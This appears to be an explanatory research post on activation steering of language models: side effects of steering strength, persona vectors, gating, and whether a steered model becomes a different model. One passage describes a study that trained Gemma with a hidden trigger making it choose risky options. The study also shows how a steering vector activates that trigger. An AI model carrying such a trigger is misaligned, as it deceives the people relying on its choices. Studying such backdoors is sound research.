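| Looking up 32 invented pairs | 100 | 91 |

In the first four tasks, the fixed change mostly had to select something the model could already do, and it worked well for all except capitals. In the last task, the instruction contained a list of invented pairs that the model could not have known, so the weight changes had to store the list. Performance on this task fell considerably when the question's format differed from the one used to compute the changes.

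The prompt objection is strong where a prompt could have the same effect as the vector, as it could for many dispositions, and weaker where a vector gets results that no prompt can match. Such results are possible because a vector can push activations anywhere, including to values that no text produces. The best constant vector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have raised its score higher than any prompt could. Even then, the difference in outputs would not show that the vector had replaced the model's way of solving problems.

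### How side effects grow with strength

If changing one ability altered most of the network's computation, we would expect the other abilities to change too. Side effects are therefore some evidence about how far a vector's influence spreads, though they depend heavily on the steering strength.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure this. The researchers varied the strength of each of 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU changed little between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range, and to their surprise the range was the same for all 29 features. Even within that range, steering was not very selective. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's score for gender bias by 10% and for age bias by 13%.

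Later studies found that steering at strengths people would want to use can considerably reduce a model's other abilities. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, from Anthropic's fellows programme, concerns persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as a tendency to make things up. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 recent facts, which raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93%. They then steered it against making things up. At the strength that brought this tendency down to its normal level, accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%, and the MMLU score fell too. When they instead steered only during fine-tuning, accuracy on the new facts was 79% and the MMLU score hardly fell.

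Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire that chooses SAE features and their strengths from a description. They asked for 14 styles, such as "humorous" or "concise", while two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions with written reasoning. A judge model rated each reply's coherence on a five-point scale.

| | 8B, accuracy | 8B, coherence | 70B, accuracy | 70B, coherence |
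|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for a style | 64.1% | 4.6 | 85.5% | 4.9 |
| Request in the prompt | 66.2% | 4.6 | 86.9% | 4.9 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.2 | 73.4% | 3.9 |
| Both | 52.9% | 2.5 | 79.0% | 4.4 |

Auto Steer produced the requested style somewhat more strongly than prompting did, by about 0.4 points on a similar scale. Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it didn't mark its answer properly, as often happened with incoherent replies, so the loss of accuracy does not show that the models had lost the knowledge. They also tested only the steering strengths the tool chose, and weaker steering might have reduced accuracy less.

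A mathematical result suggests that weak steering does little damage. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that, in a simplified setting, steering always makes a model's predictions of its training text worse on average, and that at small strengths this damage grows with the square of the strength. Xu and colleagues found that the intended effect grows roughly in proportion to strength at first, then levels off. If both rules hold, halving a small strength halves the effect but cuts the damage to a quarter.

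Steering can still raise a model's score on a particular task, since the theorem concerns prediction over the whole training set. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct became more accurate on GSM8K and a test of common sense as the steering strength increased, but its accuracy began to fall at 0.5. We can't compare this strength with Anthropic's limit of 5, because vectors differ in length and researchers scale them differently.

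Other studies report only small side effects. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a marginal drop in benchmark scores over the range of steering strengths that had the desired effect. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues compared four ways to reduce bias and found that steering with tuned vectors affected MMLU scores the least.

Xu and colleagues suggest that strong steering damages a model's output because it moves activations outside the limited region that training prepared later layers to handle. They tested steering vectors, adapters and direct changes to the weights on two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. All three methods produced similar curves, with the most usable text near zero strength and less as strength increased in either direction. The damage seems to depend on how far the activations move, regardless of which of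 these methods moves them.

These results give the sceptic only limited support. Strong steering does disturb much of the computation, but it produces a damaged version of the same model rather than another competent one. Most of these vectors were also for styles and attitudes, so they can't show how much of the computation a vector would have to alter to raise general ability.

### The same parts used in a different way

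The sceptic's claim is most plausible when "different model" means a different mechanism. That could refer to the mechanisms a network has or to the ones it uses on a particular input. A constant vector can change which ones it uses, by a surprisingly indirect route.

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to choose risky options when a trigger was present in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. A single vector, added at the last token of every prompt, produced the right choice on nearly all new examples of the same kind, even though the vector was the same with or without the trigger. It probably changes the queries of the attention heads at that token so that they pick up information from the trigger if it is present, which makes the risky choice more likely. When the researchers restored the heads' original queries in all layers, the trigger stopped working.

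They call this evidence preliminary, and neither the vector nor the adapter enabled the model to report that it had a trigger. But the example shows how a constant vector can redirect information through a network without adding new parts. Prompts routinely do this too, so it is not a good reason to call the steered model a different model.

Researchers could test whether a steered model still solves problems the same way as the unsteered model. For arithmetic, they would find the parts that the unsteered model needs, such as the attention heads that carry the numbers in Llama, and remove the same parts from the steered model. If the steered model's score also collapsed, the vector would be relying on those parts. If the score stayed about the same, the steered model would be doing the arithmetic in a different way.

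### Borrowing a stronger model's activations

A thought experiment shows what it would take for steering to replace a model. Take a weak and a strong model with the same number of layers, the same width and the same final readout. At every token, run both models on the text so far and add the difference between their final activations to the weak one:

h_weak + (h_strong − h_weak) = h_strong

Suppose the weak model's activation at one token is (1, 2, 7) and the strong model's is (4, 0, 5). To match it, we add (3, −2, −2) to the weak model's activation. At the next token the activations might be (0, 5, 1) and (2, 2, 2), so we add (2, −3, 1).

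The weak model now gives exactly the same probabilities as the strong one, but the strong model did all the computation behind them. The weak model's activation cancels out of the equation, so we could replace the weak model with a network of random weights and get the same answers. Someone who saw only the weak model's scores would wrongly conclude that steering had made it generally intelligent, because it would pass every exam the strong model passes.

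Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, use the same difference, which they call an oracle, with a fine-tuned model as the strong model and its original as the weak one. The oracle is no use in practice, since anyone who can compute it already has the fine-tuned model, but it is a target for methods that need less compute. Their own method trains a small function at each layer that takes the original model's activation and computes what to add to it. On average, it came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training only 0.04% as many parameters, and it did not require running a second model.

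The weak model contributes more if we add the difference between the two models' activations earlier. If we add it once, after layer 5 of 32, the weak model's remaining 27 layers have to do the rest of the computation. They may fail because they have not learned to process the strong model's activations, but if they succeed, both models have contributed to the result.

We can also split the differences into a constant part and a part that varies. Suppose the differences at two tokens are (4, 3) and (4, −3). Their average is (4, 0), which we could add at every token without running the strong model again. This average accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the squared length of the differences. The remaining parts, (0, 3) and (0, −3), depend on the token.

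The useful experiment is to add only the average to the weak model and measure how much of the gap in scores it closes. If it closes most of the gap, the weak model must already have been able to do most of the computation, as Gemma was in the city task. If it closes almost none, the strong model's advantage lies in what it computes separately for each problem. The percentage of squared length isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because the part that varies between problems might be small and still contain the answer.

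### Where substitution begins

Several cases fall between adding a constant vector and adding a full set of activations from another model. The table orders them by how much information the addition can carry about the particular problem.

| What we add | Example | What it can convey about the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The same vector every time | The vectors that made Qwen an assistant | Nothing |
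| One vector with a gate | A rank-1 adapter | Whether, or how strongly, the vector applies here |
| One of several vectors, chosen by a second model | The hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model | Which kind of step to take next |
| A vector computed by a trained function | The method of Adila and colleagues | Possibly part of the solution |
| The difference from a strong model | The thought experiment | The whole solution |

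A gate can greatly reduce side effects. *PERSONA* (2026) describes a method that predicts how strongly to apply personality vectors to each input. On MMLU, it predicted strengths close to zero, and the scores held up. Such gating is useful for an assistant, but this result shows only that the vectors do no harm when they are barely applied.

This ordering doesn't depend on whether the vector is added to the activations or to the weights. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts steering vectors into rank-1 changes to individual parts of the network, and each change acts mainly on relevant inputs. The result is an ordinary file of weights that behaves like a gated vector.

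A steered model starts to become a different model when the added part does computation on a particular problem that the original network would otherwise have to do. A constant vector does none of this computation, and a gate that measures one direction in the network's own activations does very little. The hybrid has started to become a different model because the reasoning model chooses the next step in place of the original network.

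A constant vector is the same for every input, so if one raised general ability, the network would still be solving every problem with its own weights. It would be a different model only in the sense that changing any bias makes a different model, or in the sense that its outputs had changed, which a prompt can also do. This holds even if general ability is spread over the whole network. Steering does produce a different model when a second model supplies the answers through what is added.

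Trained functions are the hardest to classify. A function 0.04% the size of an 8-billion-parameter model has 3.2 million parameters, enough to store procedures that the original network lacked. Researchers could test whether such a function does arithmetic itself by disabling the network's own arithmetic and checking whether the steered model still gets sums right.
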